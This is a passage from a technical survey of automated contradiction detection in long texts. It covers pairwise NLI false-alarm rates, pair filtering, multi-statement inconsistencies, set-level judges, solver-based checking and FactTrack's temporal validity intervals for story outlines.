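Even if the judge found all five conflicts, precision would rise only to 2.5%. To reach a precision of one half with four correct alarms, the judge could raise at most four false alarms in 19,895 pairs, a rate of about 0.02%. Precision is lower for longer texts, because the number of pairs probably grows faster than the number of conflicts. With 2,000 facts and 50 conflicts, the original judge would raise 40 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones, for a precision of 0.2%.

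All of this depends on conflicts being rare, and the evidence on how rare they are is mixed. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a dataset that compares single propositions with related documents, contains very few contradictions. *FACTTRACK* (2024), a method for story outlines, estimates that about 3% of fact pairs conflict, but GPT-4 labeled the pairs, so the estimate includes GPT-4's false positives.

Ordinary NLI tests are too small to show whether a judge's false-alarm rate is low enough. Even with no false alarms, a test needs about 15,000 compatible pairs to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02%. Researchers usually choose judges by overall accuracy instead. For example, *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) compared 13 models on pairs where at least 80% of annotators had agreed on the label. This comparison ranks the models on clear cases,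 but can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.02% from one of 0.1%.

Now take a text with no contradictions. If the judge's errors are independent, it gets all N pairs right with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With 19,900 pairs and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 98%. Bringing that chance below 5% would require a judge that raises only one false alarm in about 390,000 pairs. A checker therefore can't confirm that a long text is consistent by raising no alarms, unless its judge raises far fewer false alarms than the one that gave a precision of one half.

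The errors are not independent, though. Each fact takes part in 199 pairs, so one badly split fact, such as Tom's boast without its attribution, can cause many false alarms. A judge that confuses closing for the night with closing for good will also make the same mistake about each evening. The average number of false alarms is still N × f, because averages add up whether or not errors are independent. But the alarms come in clusters, so more texts have none. A rate of 0.02% gives about four false alarms per text. If they always came in groups of eight, about 39% of consistent texts would have an alarm, compared with 98% if errors were independent. Clustered alarms are also easier for the editor to check if the report groups them by the fact they share.

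### When one conflict decides the verdict

Errors add up even in a single sentence. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) split the hypotheses in the test set of Bowman and colleagues into atomic facts and had a small classifier compare each fact with the premise. A hypothesis counted as a contradiction if any of its facts contradicted the premise, and as entailed only if the premise entailed all of them. This rule is logically sound. In one example, the premise describes men reading and talking in a courtyard, and the hypothesis describes them throwing books and talking outside in a courtyard. The men aren't throwing books, so the hypothesis is false. But each additional fact gives the classifier another chance to raise a false alarm.

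Huang also tried two other ways to reach a verdict. One adds up the classifier's probabilities for each label across the facts and picks the label with the highest total. The other judges the hypothesis whole. The last three columns give precision and recall for contradictions:

| Facts in the hypothesis | Hypotheses | Any one fact decides | Summed probabilities | Whole hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
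| 1 | 8,767 | 94.0% / 94.9% | 94.0% / 94.9% | 94.0% / 95.0% |
| 2 | 881 | 79.3% / 95.2% | 89.8% / 84.7% | 91.6% / 92.4% |
| 3 | 149 | 71.0% / 100% | 86.4% / 86.4% | 89.1% / 93.2% |

Under the any-one rule, precision falls from 94% to 71% while recall stays high. The percentages in the last row correspond to finding all 44 contradictions and raising 18 false alarms. Because the sample is small, a 95% interval for the precision runs from about 59% to 81%. Only 27 hypotheses had four or five facts, which is too few to draw any conclusions from.

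The proposed remedy combines new training data with summed probabilities. The data consists of about 625,000 premises paired with single facts, the kind of statement the classifier will have to judge. Training on it raised the same small classifier's accuracy on three-fact hypotheses from 76.5% to 86.6% when probabilities were summed. Summing recovers most of the lost precision but lowers recall, and the courtyard example shows why recall falls. The premise supports two of the facts, that the men are talking outside and that they are in a courtyard, and contradicts the third. A classifier that is certain and right about all three gives entailment a total of 2 and contradiction a total of 1, so the method wrongly picks entailment.

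Summing would be useless for a long text, where thousands of compatible pairs would outweigh any real conflict. A checker has to keep the any-one rule and reduce errors by using a better judge or comparing fewer pairs. Judging the whole hypothesis worked better than summing for hypotheses with two or three facts, which fits the earlier finding that splitting does little for short inputs.

### Small classifiers and language models as judges

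A small NLI classifier, such as the DeBERTa models that many of these studies use, takes both facts as input and returns a probability for each label. It runs on ordinary hardware and costs very little per pair. A prompted language model is slower and more expensive, but it can follow instructions about what counts as a conflict and use the surrounding text. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds, with ten requests sent at a time. At that speed, 19,900 pairs would take about 50 minutes, and the 242 million pairs of the novel would take more than a year.

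Classifiers tend to raise false alarms because the annotators who labelled their training data usually assumed that both sentences in a pair described the same scene. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, give an example in which one sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called this a contradiction, although nothing suggests that the man is in the race car. A classifier that learns from such pairs will find conflicts between facts about different people, places and days, which make up most of the pairs in a novel.

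To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues labelled 1,143 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence, only 66 of which were contradictions. A classifier trained on five NLI datasets found 92% of the contradictions, but its precision was about 16%. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra found 59%, with a precision of 37%. The test is harder than a random sample because the researchers chose pairs that another classifier had already labelled as entailment or contradiction. Removing training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction whose sentences shared few words raised the first classifier's precision to 20% and lowered its recall to 85%.

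Sami and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on the same pairs. They planted 100 contradictions in the personnel policies of a local government and 50 in those of the University of South Florida, and filtered the pairs before judging them. DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.61 on the government policies and 0.47 on the university's. GPT-5.1 reached 0.77 and 0.71 when given only the two clauses, and 0.84 and 0.87 when also given the five clauses on either side of each. On the government policies, this context cut false alarms from 29 to 5, while correct detections fell from 81 to 76. The context helps because policies often state a rule in one clause and an exception in the next. The false-alarm counts are somewhat low because they leave out pairs that match a planted clause with the wrong partner, which an editor would still have to read.

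A language model is not always the better judge. When the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 saw only the clauses, it accepted every candidate pair and scored 0.45 on the government policies, below DeBERTa. With context, its score rose to 0.75. More context does not always help, however. An agent that could search the documents scored only 0.69, and Sami and colleagues think the extra text let it explain conflicts away using unrelated material.

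In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) found both false positives and false negatives from his classifier. He looked for privacy policies that describe practices undermining their own promises. This category is broader than internal contradiction, because both statements can be true and still mislead. A DeBERTa classifier screened pairs of promises and practices, and three language models from different companies then voted on them. The three models unanimously rejected 562 pairs that the classifier had given a contradiction score above 0.95. One of these, with a score of 0.9997, paired Roblox's promise not to share video data with a statement that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. A higher threshold would not have removed that pair. In an earlier pilot with longer passages, the language models confirmed 126 pairs, and the classifier had scored 112 of them below the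 threshold.

The language models also make mistakes. In the same pilot, a human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs genuine, but the models dismissed 57 of the 71, including at least 31 that the reviewer considered genuine. They sometimes read a promise too literally or excused the practice. Voting only partly corrects this, because models from different companies may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Nobody has compared the votes with privacy lawyers' judgments, so the precision of the final list is unknown.

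### Choosing which pairs to compare

Filtering saves money and can improve precision. If a filter cut the 19,900 pairs to 400 and kept all five conflicts, the judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about four false alarms, and precision would be about one half. This estimate is optimistic because the surviving pairs are the ones that look most like conflicts. The pair of facts about the Harrow ferry's daily service and its closure in 1947 will pass any sensible filter, and a judge is much more likely to get that pair wrong than one that combines a fact about the ferry with a fact about a wedding. Filtering helps most with classifiers, which make many of their mistakes on unrelated pairs.

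The simplest filter keeps pairs of facts that mention the same person, place or thing. It keeps the pair about Edith Vance's death and her trip in the rowing boat, but it would discard a pair giving two birthdays for a singer if one fact called the singer Danzig and the other Anzalone. It would also discard the pair that puts an iPhone in Victorian London, because the two facts have no entity in common. One solution is to compare the few facts about the setting with every other fact. For five such facts in a list of 200, this adds fewer than 1,000 pairs. The filter also leaves many pairs about the main character. If 60 of the 200 facts mention the heroine, it keeps all 1,770 pairs of those facts.

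Filtering pairs by shared words is a cruder version of the same idea. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation in retrieved documents, uses word overlap to cut the average number of pairs per question from 971 to 38, which avoids 96% of the calls to its NLI model. This filter can miss conflicts between statements that use different words.

Filtering by topic limits comparisons to facts in the same or related categories. Brackin started with 95,585 pairs of promises and practices from 123 companies. Filtering by category and removing pairs from the same passage left 53,797. Applying rules about who acts, what happens to the data and under what conditions reduced these to 15,112. The whole run, including extracting the statements, cost about $8. His categories leave out data retention and security, so the checker cannot detect when an archiving practice breaks a promise to delete data.

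Rules that look safe can discard real contradictions. Brackin added a rule to discard pairs that involve standard exceptions, such as sharing data with service providers. In an earlier run without the rule, the judges had confirmed 8 of 30 such pairs (27%), compared with 9.5% of the pairs that passed the rule. Either the rule was removing real conflicts or the judges confirmed these pairs too readily, and it is impossible to tell which without human labels.

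Filters by meaning use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A checker can keep all pairs above a cut-off or pair each fact with its K nearest neighbours. Keeping K neighbours leaves at most n × K pairs for n facts, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sami and colleagues kept 25 neighbours for each of 1,755 clauses, which reduced 1.5 million pairs to about 31,000.

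A similarity cut-off is riskier. Brackin's first run sent only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the judges. He later repeated the study with new models and also sent the judges flagged pairs below the cut-off. They confirmed these at rates similar to those for pairs above it, and the share of companies with a confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. *BioDivergence* (2026), which looks for conflicting claims in biomedical abstracts, combines similarity with other signals. It gives equal weight to similarity and signs of disagreement, adds smaller weights for shared entities and matching types of claim, and subtracts a penalty based on publication year.

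### Searching for contradictions directly

Similarity search tends to retrieve sentences that agree rather than sentences that contradict each other. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *SparseCL* that two texts close to a third are also close to each other, but two texts that contradict a third need not contradict each other. For example, "The town had 1,200 residents" and "The town's population was 1,200" both contradict "The town had 1,400 residents", but they agree with each other. An embedding that placed contradictory sentences close together would therefore place these two close together as well. A classifier that processes both texts together avoids the problem, but it was at least 200 times slower than comparing stored embeddings.

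One method adds a second embedding, trained so that a contradiction differs greatly from the original text in a few numbers, while a paraphrase differs slightly in many. The search score is the cosine similarity plus a weighted measure of how concentrated the difference is. On one set of passages, this raised the ranking score from 0.600 to 0.909, where 1 is perfect.

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, found that part of this gain came from recognizing the style of the contradictions, which GPT-4 had written. When they replaced each query's second embedding with an average one, so that this part of the score no longer depended on the query, the method kept 28% to 79% of its gain on three datasets. They then built a fairer test from real Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. For each query, the search had to rank the contradicting sentence above the one that the query paraphrased. Cosine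 similarity did this for 1.2% of queries, and the method of Xu and colleagues did it for 12.1%.

Their own method reached 39.9%. It gives each sentence a set of slots, each with a commitment a between 0 and 1 for whether the sentence fills the slot, and a value v for what it puts there. The clash between sentences q and d, averaged over m slots, is

K(q, d) = (1/m) × Σ a_q × a_d × ‖v_q − v_d‖²

A slot adds to the clash only if both sentences fill it and the values differ, so a fact that one sentence leaves out causes no clash. The trained model uses the slots mostly to record which numbers a sentence mentions. It ignores the size of the numbers, so 6 and 7 clash as much as 6 and 90, and "about 1,200" clashes with "1,250". A judge would have to remove the false alarms caused by rounding.

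The poor result of cosine similarity matters less for a pairwise check, because the contradiction only has to be among the neighbours that the checker passes to the judge, not ranked first. The ranking scores of Banerjee and Usbeck imply that cosine similarity put the contradiction in the top ten for more than 80% of queries, usually just behind the paraphrase. However, these sentences differed in a single fact, and contradictions that are worded differently are harder to find.

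Sami and colleagues deal with differences in wording in two ways. They first add a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and to whom it applies. This raised the share of planted contradictions with a match in the top 20 from 74% to 98% on the university policies, but only from 80% to 81% on the government ones. They then have a language model invent a statement contradicting each clause, and rank the neighbours by their similarity to both the clause and the invented statement. This raised the government figure to 88%. Ranking by the invented statement alone gave 92%, but ranked the real contradiction lower on average.

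The method misses any contradiction that the filter discards, because the pair never reaches the judge. In the government policies, 8 of the 100 planted contradictions were lost before the final judge, GPT-5.1. It rejected another 16, mostly on the grounds that the clauses governed different situations. The final judges found between 82% and 94% of the contradictions within one document, compared with 55% to 59% of those between documents. The method also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, in the university's regulations and a federal personnel manual. One university regulation requires employees to be in pay status to receive any pay increase, yet guarantees those returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases that they missed.

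## Contradictions that need three or more statements

A pair judge that never made a mistake would still miss some contradictions, because some statements conflict only in groups of three or more. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give the example of a train:

1. Either the train arrives at 8 AM or it arrives at 9 AM.
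2. The train does not arrive at 8 AM.
3. The train does not arrive at 9 AM.

Any two of the three statements can be true together. Statements 1 and 2 are both true if the train arrives at 9, 1 and 3 if it arrives at 8, and 2 and 3 if it arrives at noon. But no arrival time makes all three true.

These statements form a minimal inconsistent set. They cannot all be true, but dropping any one of them restores consistency. *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives the logical definition, in which no assignment of true and false satisfies the whole set, but every smaller subset can be satisfied. "The train is blue" would not belong to the set, because the other statements are inconsistent without it. A conflicting pair is a minimal inconsistent set with two members, and a pairwise check can find only sets of that size.

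In stories, dates and ages can easily produce contradictions that involve three or more statements. Suppose a novel mentions in three different chapters that Nora was born in 1902, that she was 30 when she married, and that she married in 1925. Someone born in 1902 was 22 or 23 in 1925, so the three facts conflict. But any two of them are compatible. If she was born in 1902 and married at 30, the wedding was in 1932 or 1933. If she was 30 when she married in 1925, she was born in 1894 or 1895. If she was born in 1902 and married in 1925, she married young. A judge that sees only two of the facts at a time therefore correctly accepts all three pairs and misses the contradiction.

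Some contradictions need three or more facts only because of how the text was split. In the ferry paragraph, Edith Vance's death in 1940 conflicts directly with her carrying the mail in March 1947 only because the splitter included the date in the second fact. If it had written "Edith Vance carried the mail across during the closure", the contradiction would need a third fact, that the ferry closed only once, in March 1947. Including dates in the facts they apply to therefore turns some three-fact contradictions into contradictions between two facts.

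A minimal inconsistent set can also contain many more than three statements. If a budget's total is 500 euros higher than the sum of its twelve items, it takes all thirteen figures to show the mistake, since any missing item could account for the difference. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs chains of any length in which changing a single claim changes whether the whole set is consistent. For example, each claim except the last might state whether somebody flipped a light switch during a certain hour of the night, and the last might state that the light was in the same state at the end of the night as at the start. The claims conflict if the number of flips is odd, and a reader has to check all of them to find out.

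### Why testing triples does not help

Two hundred facts make 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples, 66 times the number of pairs. At the speed Sami and colleagues reported for GPT-5.1, judging them all would take more than two days. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would produce about four false alarms on the pairs and about 263 on the triples. Each conflicting pair would also appear in 198 triples. Checking triples would still miss the contradiction in the budget, and there are almost 65 million groups of four.

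Reliable examples for testing such a judge are also hard to get. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) had a language model write groups of three documents in which the third is meant to make the first two incompatible. In their example, the Smiths always spend their winter vacation in the tropics, they ski every winter, and they take only one vacation a year. Two annotators found contradictions in only 17 of 40 such groups, compared with 84 of 100 examples with a direct conflict. I suspect that some of the groups contain no contradiction, though Gokul and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are subtle. The Smiths could ski near home, and another group consists of two identical descriptions of a painter and a statement that he devotes himself to a single pursuit. The Claude 3 and Llama 3 models in the study did worse on these groups than on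 conflicting pairs of documents, but the doubtful labels make this result hard to interpret.

### Judging a whole set at once

Song and colleagues propose set-consistency verification, a task in which a judge receives any number of statements and decides whether they can all be true. They built two datasets for it, each averaging about 3.5 statements per set.

Set-LConVQA contains short questions and answers that originally described photographs. One inconsistent set has the answers that the desk's colour is brown, that the desk is brown and that it is pink. Set-SNLI starts from Bowman and colleagues' sentence pairs. A language model writes the negation of each sentence, and fixed rules combine the results into statements with "if" and "or". For the tests, Song and colleagues also merged up to four sets into one.

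Their own judge, SC-Energy, is a small language model that reads all the statements together and returns a single number, the energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. Training compares a consistent set C with an inconsistent set I and uses a margin loss:

L = max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α)

The loss is zero once the inconsistent set's energy exceeds the consistent set's by at least the margin α. If α is 1 and the energies are 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two energies further apart. The method then classifies a set as inconsistent if its energy is above a threshold, which the researchers choose on separate data.

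Six of the eight kinds of comparison compare a consistent set, either alone or merged with another consistent set, with an inconsistent set that is alone, merged with a consistent set, or merged with another inconsistent set. The other two teach the model degrees of inconsistency. An inconsistent set should have lower energy when it is merged with consistent statements and higher energy when it is merged with a second inconsistent set.

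This ranking seems unsuitable for a novel, where one contradiction may be among thousands of compatible facts. Those compatible facts would lower the energy of the inconsistent text. Song and colleagues also expect larger consistent sets to have higher energies than smaller ones, so a single threshold might not separate long consistent texts from long inconsistent ones.

The researchers compared judging each set of statements as a whole with judging every pair in it. In the pairwise method, a set counts as inconsistent if any pair is flagged. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for consistent sets and the F1 for inconsistent sets. Calling every set inconsistent would score 0.416.

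| Judge | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.584 | 0.919 | 0.533 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.780 | 0.964 | 0.588 | 0.918 |
| o3-mini, step-by-step reasoning | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |
| Energy model trained on the same dataset | 0.697 | 0.987 | 0.563 | 0.981 |

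Every inconsistent set in Set-LConVQA contains two answers that conflict directly, so a perfect pairwise judge would identify every one. Conflicts that need three or more statements therefore can't explain why the pairwise check does worse on this dataset.

The likely cause is that false alarms accumulate. Merging four sets gives about 14 answers, or 91 pairs, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of pairs would call about 60% of consistent merged sets inconsistent. Song and colleagues do report that pairwise judging tends to call sets inconsistent. When they let a set pass despite some flagged pairs, the trained models scored best with a tolerance of roughly 20% to 40% of all pairs. Some of these flags may be correct, because merging can combine an answer about a brown desk in one photograph with an answer about a white desk in another, and the researchers still count the merged set as consistent.

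Missing triples may explain part of the gap on Set-SNLI, but only 5 of the 17 rules that generate its inconsistent sets produce sets without a conflicting pair. In one published example, one statement denies that any couple is walking together, and another says that a couple is either strolling hand in hand or walking together. These two already conflict, since a couple strolling hand in hand is walking together. Song and colleagues do not score the sets without a conflicting pair separately, so their results do not measure how much a pairwise check loses by missing larger conflicts. The best evidence is indirect. With o3-mini reasoning step by step, the gap between the two methods shrinks to 0.07 on Set-LConVQA but remains 0.26 on Set-SNLI.

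SC-Energy's high scores also depend on training on the same kind of data it is tested on. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI and 0.508 on Set-LConVQA, not far above what it would get by labeling everything inconsistent. With 100 examples from the new dataset, the scores rose to 0.666 and 0.872. A novel differs from both datasets far more than they differ from each other, and its facts would not fit into the small model's input.

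### Finding the statements that conflict

Knowing that a set of 200 facts contains a contradiction is of little use to an editor who doesn't know which few facts cause it. SC-Energy can find them by testing the removal of each statement, dropping the one whose removal lowers the energy most, and repeating this until the remaining set is judged consistent. On larger sets from Set-LConVQA, it identified exactly the right statements in 92% of cases, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3-mini.

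QXR, a method by He and colleagues, uses a faster search. It has a language model check whether half of the facts are consistent. If they are not, the search continues within that half; otherwise, it checks the other half. If both halves pass but the full list does not, the conflict must involve facts from both. Suppose Nora's birth year, in the first half, conflicts with her age and wedding date, in the second. The search keeps the second half fixed and narrows down the first until only the birth year remains. It then keeps the birth year and narrows down the second half to the age and the wedding date.

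If the judge makes no errors, finding k conflicting facts among N by repeatedly halving the list takes a number of questions proportional to k log N. Finding three conflicting facts among 200 takes a few dozen questions, whereas checking every triple takes 1.3 million. But the judge must first notice that the full list contains a conflict, and one wrong answer can make the search continue in the wrong half.

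He et al. tested QXR on lists of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, aiming to remove contradictions while keeping as many valid claims as possible. On the VitaminC lists, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when picking the largest consistent subset in one step, and 97% with QXR. On the FEVER lists, the one-step method did slightly better, keeping 98% against 96% with QXR. The planted conflicts in the VitaminC lists are all between pairs of claims, so the large gain is evidence that searching in steps helps locate conflicts, but it doesn't show that QXR finds conflicts a pairwise check would miss.

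### Grouping facts by person or thing

A checker can also gather all the facts about one person, place or thing and judge them together. Nora's birth year, age and wedding date are then in the same list, so the checker can use subtraction to test whether they agree. If 60 facts mention the heroine, the checker judges one list instead of 1,770 pairs.

Some existing systems already organise facts this way for other purposes. *EmbGen* (2026), a method for producing training material, merges the descriptions of each entity and then prompts a model to settle any conflicts in a single definitive explanation. A contradiction checker would need to tell the model to leave conflicts unresolved, just as a splitter must not correct the text. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of each character's state, relationships and place in the timeline, and checks every new scene against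 it before the model writes the next one. These checks are part of the writing process, but a contradiction checker could build the same record from a finished text.

Grouping fails when the facts in a conflict do not share an entity. If the date of the ferry's closure appears only in a fact about the ferry, the list of facts about Edith Vance will not include it, and her trip during the closure will seem possible. Adding the facts about everything that Edith's list mentions would solve this but make the lists longer.

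*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a task between checking pairs of facts and checking a whole text at once. The judge receives one atomic fact and a collection of passages, and decides whether the passages together refute the fact. Two hundred facts need only 200 checks, and each check can reveal a contradiction among any number of statements if the passages contain all the others involved. Retrieving those statements is difficult because the date of a ferry closure does not look much like a fact about Edith.

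### Translating facts for a solver

A solver is a program that determines whether any values make a list of formulas true together. If p stands for "the train arrives at 8" and q for "the train arrives at 9", the three train statements become "p or q", "not p" and "not q", and none of the four combinations of true and false satisfies them. For Nora, the rule is

wedding year − birth year − 1 ≤ age ≤ wedding year − birth year

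which gives 22 ≤ 30 ≤ 23 and is false. One run covers all the facts, whatever the size of the conflict, and many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that already conflict. The solver's reasoning is exact, so false alarms come from the formulas it receives.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) used this approach to keep a model's answers to related questions consistent. The benchmark has 390 short case files, such as schedules and access rules. After each answer, the model translates its commitments into a formula. If the solver finds a conflict, the model uses the core to revise an answer. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question groups with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%.

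The translation was correct 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of case file. That is good enough for five questions but not for a long text. At 93% accuracy, translating 200 facts would produce about 14 wrong formulas. Some would raise false alarms, and others would hide real conflicts.

The solver also needs background rules. It finds no conflict between "Nora's eyes are green" and "Nora's eyes are brown" without a rule that eyes have only one colour. But a rule that is too strict creates conflicts that the text does not contain. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model that added its own rules to a problem about whether Rockie is a turtle. The solver then ruled out both that Rockie is a turtle and that Rockie is not, which can happen only if the premises conflict. The model had learned to treat its own additions as the likely cause in such cases, so it removed the rules, and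 both answers became possible again.

A core can therefore come from either a real contradiction or a bad translation. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) shows the model the conflicting constraints and asks it to decide which explanation is right. The model leaves the constraints unchanged if they match the text. In a text checker, an editor could make the same decision from the source sentences. Reducing a conflict to a minimal core takes at most one solver check per constraint, which takes little compute compared with a call to a language model.

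More recent models also do worse when working from prose than from formulas. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) gave models puzzles about laboratories whose records may have increases and decreases swapped. If laboratories A and B agree on one shared experiment, B and C agree on another, and A and C disagree on a third, no combination of swapped records explains all three results. The full puzzles had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints, and the models had to find, without a solver, the combination that satisfied the most constraints.

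GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90% of 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96% when they were given the constraints directly. When they worked from written reports in which a slightly worse answer fitted familiar biology better, their success rates were 65% and 27% respectively. Claude mostly chose the biologically expected answer. Removing the biological preference raised its success rate to 79%. With the preference still in place, asking Claude to formalise the reports and telling it that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised the rate to 92%. A model that translates a story could similarly group facts according to its expectations.

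### Reading everything together

In a whole-text check, one model reads all the facts or the entire text, so there is no need to write formulas or choose which facts to group. Reasoning models are much better at this than earlier models, at least on small puzzles. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received 380 contradictory sets of spatial relations between objects and could either answer a question about them or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. The test could not measure false alarms because every set was contradictory.

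*LogiConBench* (2026) measures both missed contradictions and false alarms. It reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already exceed 95% on existing consistency datasets, including those of Song and colleagues, and introduces harder problems with two to five logically complex statements. Without examples in the prompt, Grok 4 Fast recognised 93% of contradictions among two statements and 97% among five, but its false-alarm rate on consistent statements rose from about 5% to 25%. Checking all the statements together avoids comparing every pair, but false alarms can still increase with the number of statements.

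## Facts that change in the course of a story

In a story where Eva buys a book and walks out, "Eva is in the store" and "Eva is not in the store" are true at different times, but a judge given only the two statements will report a contradiction. Keeping dates in the facts, as with Lula's presidencies, seldom helps because fiction rarely gives dates. Readers work out when a scene happens mostly from its place in the story.

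A checker therefore has to determine when each fact holds. *TOKI* (2026), a method for managing the memory of AI agents, gives every fact a period of validity. It treats two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and predicate but different objects, and their periods overlap. In a story, the corresponding period is the fact's validity interval, the part of the timeline during which the checker takes the fact to hold. Finding this interval is the hard part, because a story usually shows that a state has ended only by narrating the event that ended it.

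*FACTTRACK* describes a checker that works out these intervals from the order of events in a story outline. The earlier estimate that about 3% of fact pairs conflict comes from the same paper.

### Pre-facts, post-facts and the timeline

Given an event, such as one point in an outline, FactTrack prompts a language model to list three kinds of facts. Pre-facts are true until the event, post-facts are true once it ends, and static facts are true throughout. For the event "After buying the book, Eva leaves the store", the pre-facts are that Eva is in the store and does not own the book. The post-facts are that she is not in the store and owns the book. A static fact might be that the store sells books. FactTrack records each static fact as both a pre-fact and a post-fact, so it only has to handle two kinds.

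The idea comes from automated planning. STRIPS, a 1971 planning program, described each action by its preconditions and effects. FactTrack does much the same with ordinary sentences. These can describe anything in a story, but a judge has to decide whether two of them conflict.

The timeline of the whole outline runs from 0 to 1. If an event occupies the stretch from l to r and has k sub-events, then sub-event i runs from l_i to r_i:

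l_i = l + (i − 1) × (r − l) / k

r_i = l + i × (r − l) / k

In an outline with three main events, each split into three, the second main event runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and its second sub-event from 4/9 to 5/9. A ten-year war and a conversation over breakfast can get intervals of equal length, which does no harm because FactTrack only checks which point comes first. It also leaves a tiny gap between neighbouring events so that their boundaries don't coincide.

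The state changes at some point during an event, but the text rarely shows exactly where, so FactTrack uses the event's boundaries. If an event runs from l to r, its pre-facts are by default true at all times up to l, the interval (−∞, l], and its post-facts are true from r onward, the interval [r, ∞). Other events in the outline can shorten both intervals.

### The four steps

FactTrack processes each new event as follows:

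1. *Decompose.* The language model splits the event into pre-facts and post-facts.
2. *Determine the interval.* FactTrack compares each new fact with the facts of the same kind that it already holds. For a post-fact it looks forward along the timeline, and for a pre-fact it looks back. The interval ends at the first fact that contradicts the new one. In the published pseudocode for pre-facts, it also ends at a fact that merely repeats it.
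3. *Detect contradictions.* FactTrack compares new pre-facts with existing post-facts and new post-facts with existing pre-facts.
4. *Update.* The new fact shortens the intervals of existing facts of the same kind that it contradicts, and joins the list.

Only facts of different kinds can produce a flag, because facts of the same kind can replace each other. Two post-facts that disagree describe a change. For example, Eva was in the store after event 4 and had left it after event 5, so the later fact replaces the earlier one. But when a post-fact disagrees with the pre-fact of a later event, no recorded event explains the change.

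In the update step, a new post-fact with the interval [l, r) affects every existing post-fact [L, R) that contradicts it and satisfies

L ≤ l ≤ R ≤ r

The old interval then becomes [L, l). If "Eva is in the store" holds from 4/9 on and "Eva left the store" from 5/9 on, the first fact's interval shrinks to [4/9, 5/9). Pre-facts work the same way in the other direction. Because new facts can shorten the intervals of old ones and vice versa, events don't have to be added in chronological order. This matters because outlines usually grow level by level, so the third main event exists before the second has any sub-events.

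For a contradiction, let the pre-fact of the later event hold over (l1, r1] and the post-fact of the earlier event over [l2, r2). FactTrack flags the pair if a classifier finds that the two statements conflict and

l1 ≤ l2 ≤ r1 ≤ r2

The middle inequality requires the earlier event to end before the later one starts. The left one requires the pre-fact to already hold when the post-fact begins, and the right one requires the post-fact to still hold when the later event starts. Both facts must therefore hold at both moments, not just at some point between them. The condition also prevents FactTrack from flagging contradictions between an event and its own sub-events, because these happen during the event rather than before or after it.

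### Eva leaves and comes back

Suppose that an outline has nine equal events, that Eva leaves the store in event 5, and that she is in the store at the start of event 9. Event 5 runs from 4/9 to 5/9, so its post-fact, "Eva is not in the store", holds over [5/9, ∞). Event 9 starts at 8/9. Its pre-fact, "Eva is in the store", starts out with the interval (−∞, 8/9], but it repeats a pre-fact of event 5, so step 2 shortens it to (4/9, 8/9]. The condition becomes

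4/9 ≤ 5/9 ≤ 8/9 ≤ ∞

which is true, and FactTrack flags the pair.

If Eva comes back in event 7, which runs from 6/9 to 7/9, that event has the pre-fact "Eva is not in the store" and the post-fact "Eva is in the store". The new post-fact shortens the interval of event 5's post-fact to [5/9, 7/9). When event 9 arrives, event 7's contrary pre-fact shortens the interval of event 9's pre-fact to (6/9, 8/9]. The left inequality now requires 6/9 ≤ 5/9 and the right one requires 8/9 ≤ 7/9. Both are false, so the method doesn't flag a contradiction.

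The two intervals still overlap from 6/9 to 7/9, the span of event 7. Eva walks in at some moment during that event, and FactTrack has no information about exactly when. A looser condition that flagged any overlap would report her return as a contradiction.

The result also depends on what the splitter extracts from event 7:

| Facts extracted from event 7 | "Eva is not in the store" (after event 5) | "Eva is in the store" (before event 9) | Flag |
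|---|---|---|---|
| Both | [5/9, 7/9) | (6/9, 8/9] | No |
| Only the post-fact | [5/9, 7/9) | (4/9, 8/9] | No |
| Only the pre-fact | [5/9, ∞) | (6/9, 8/9] | No |
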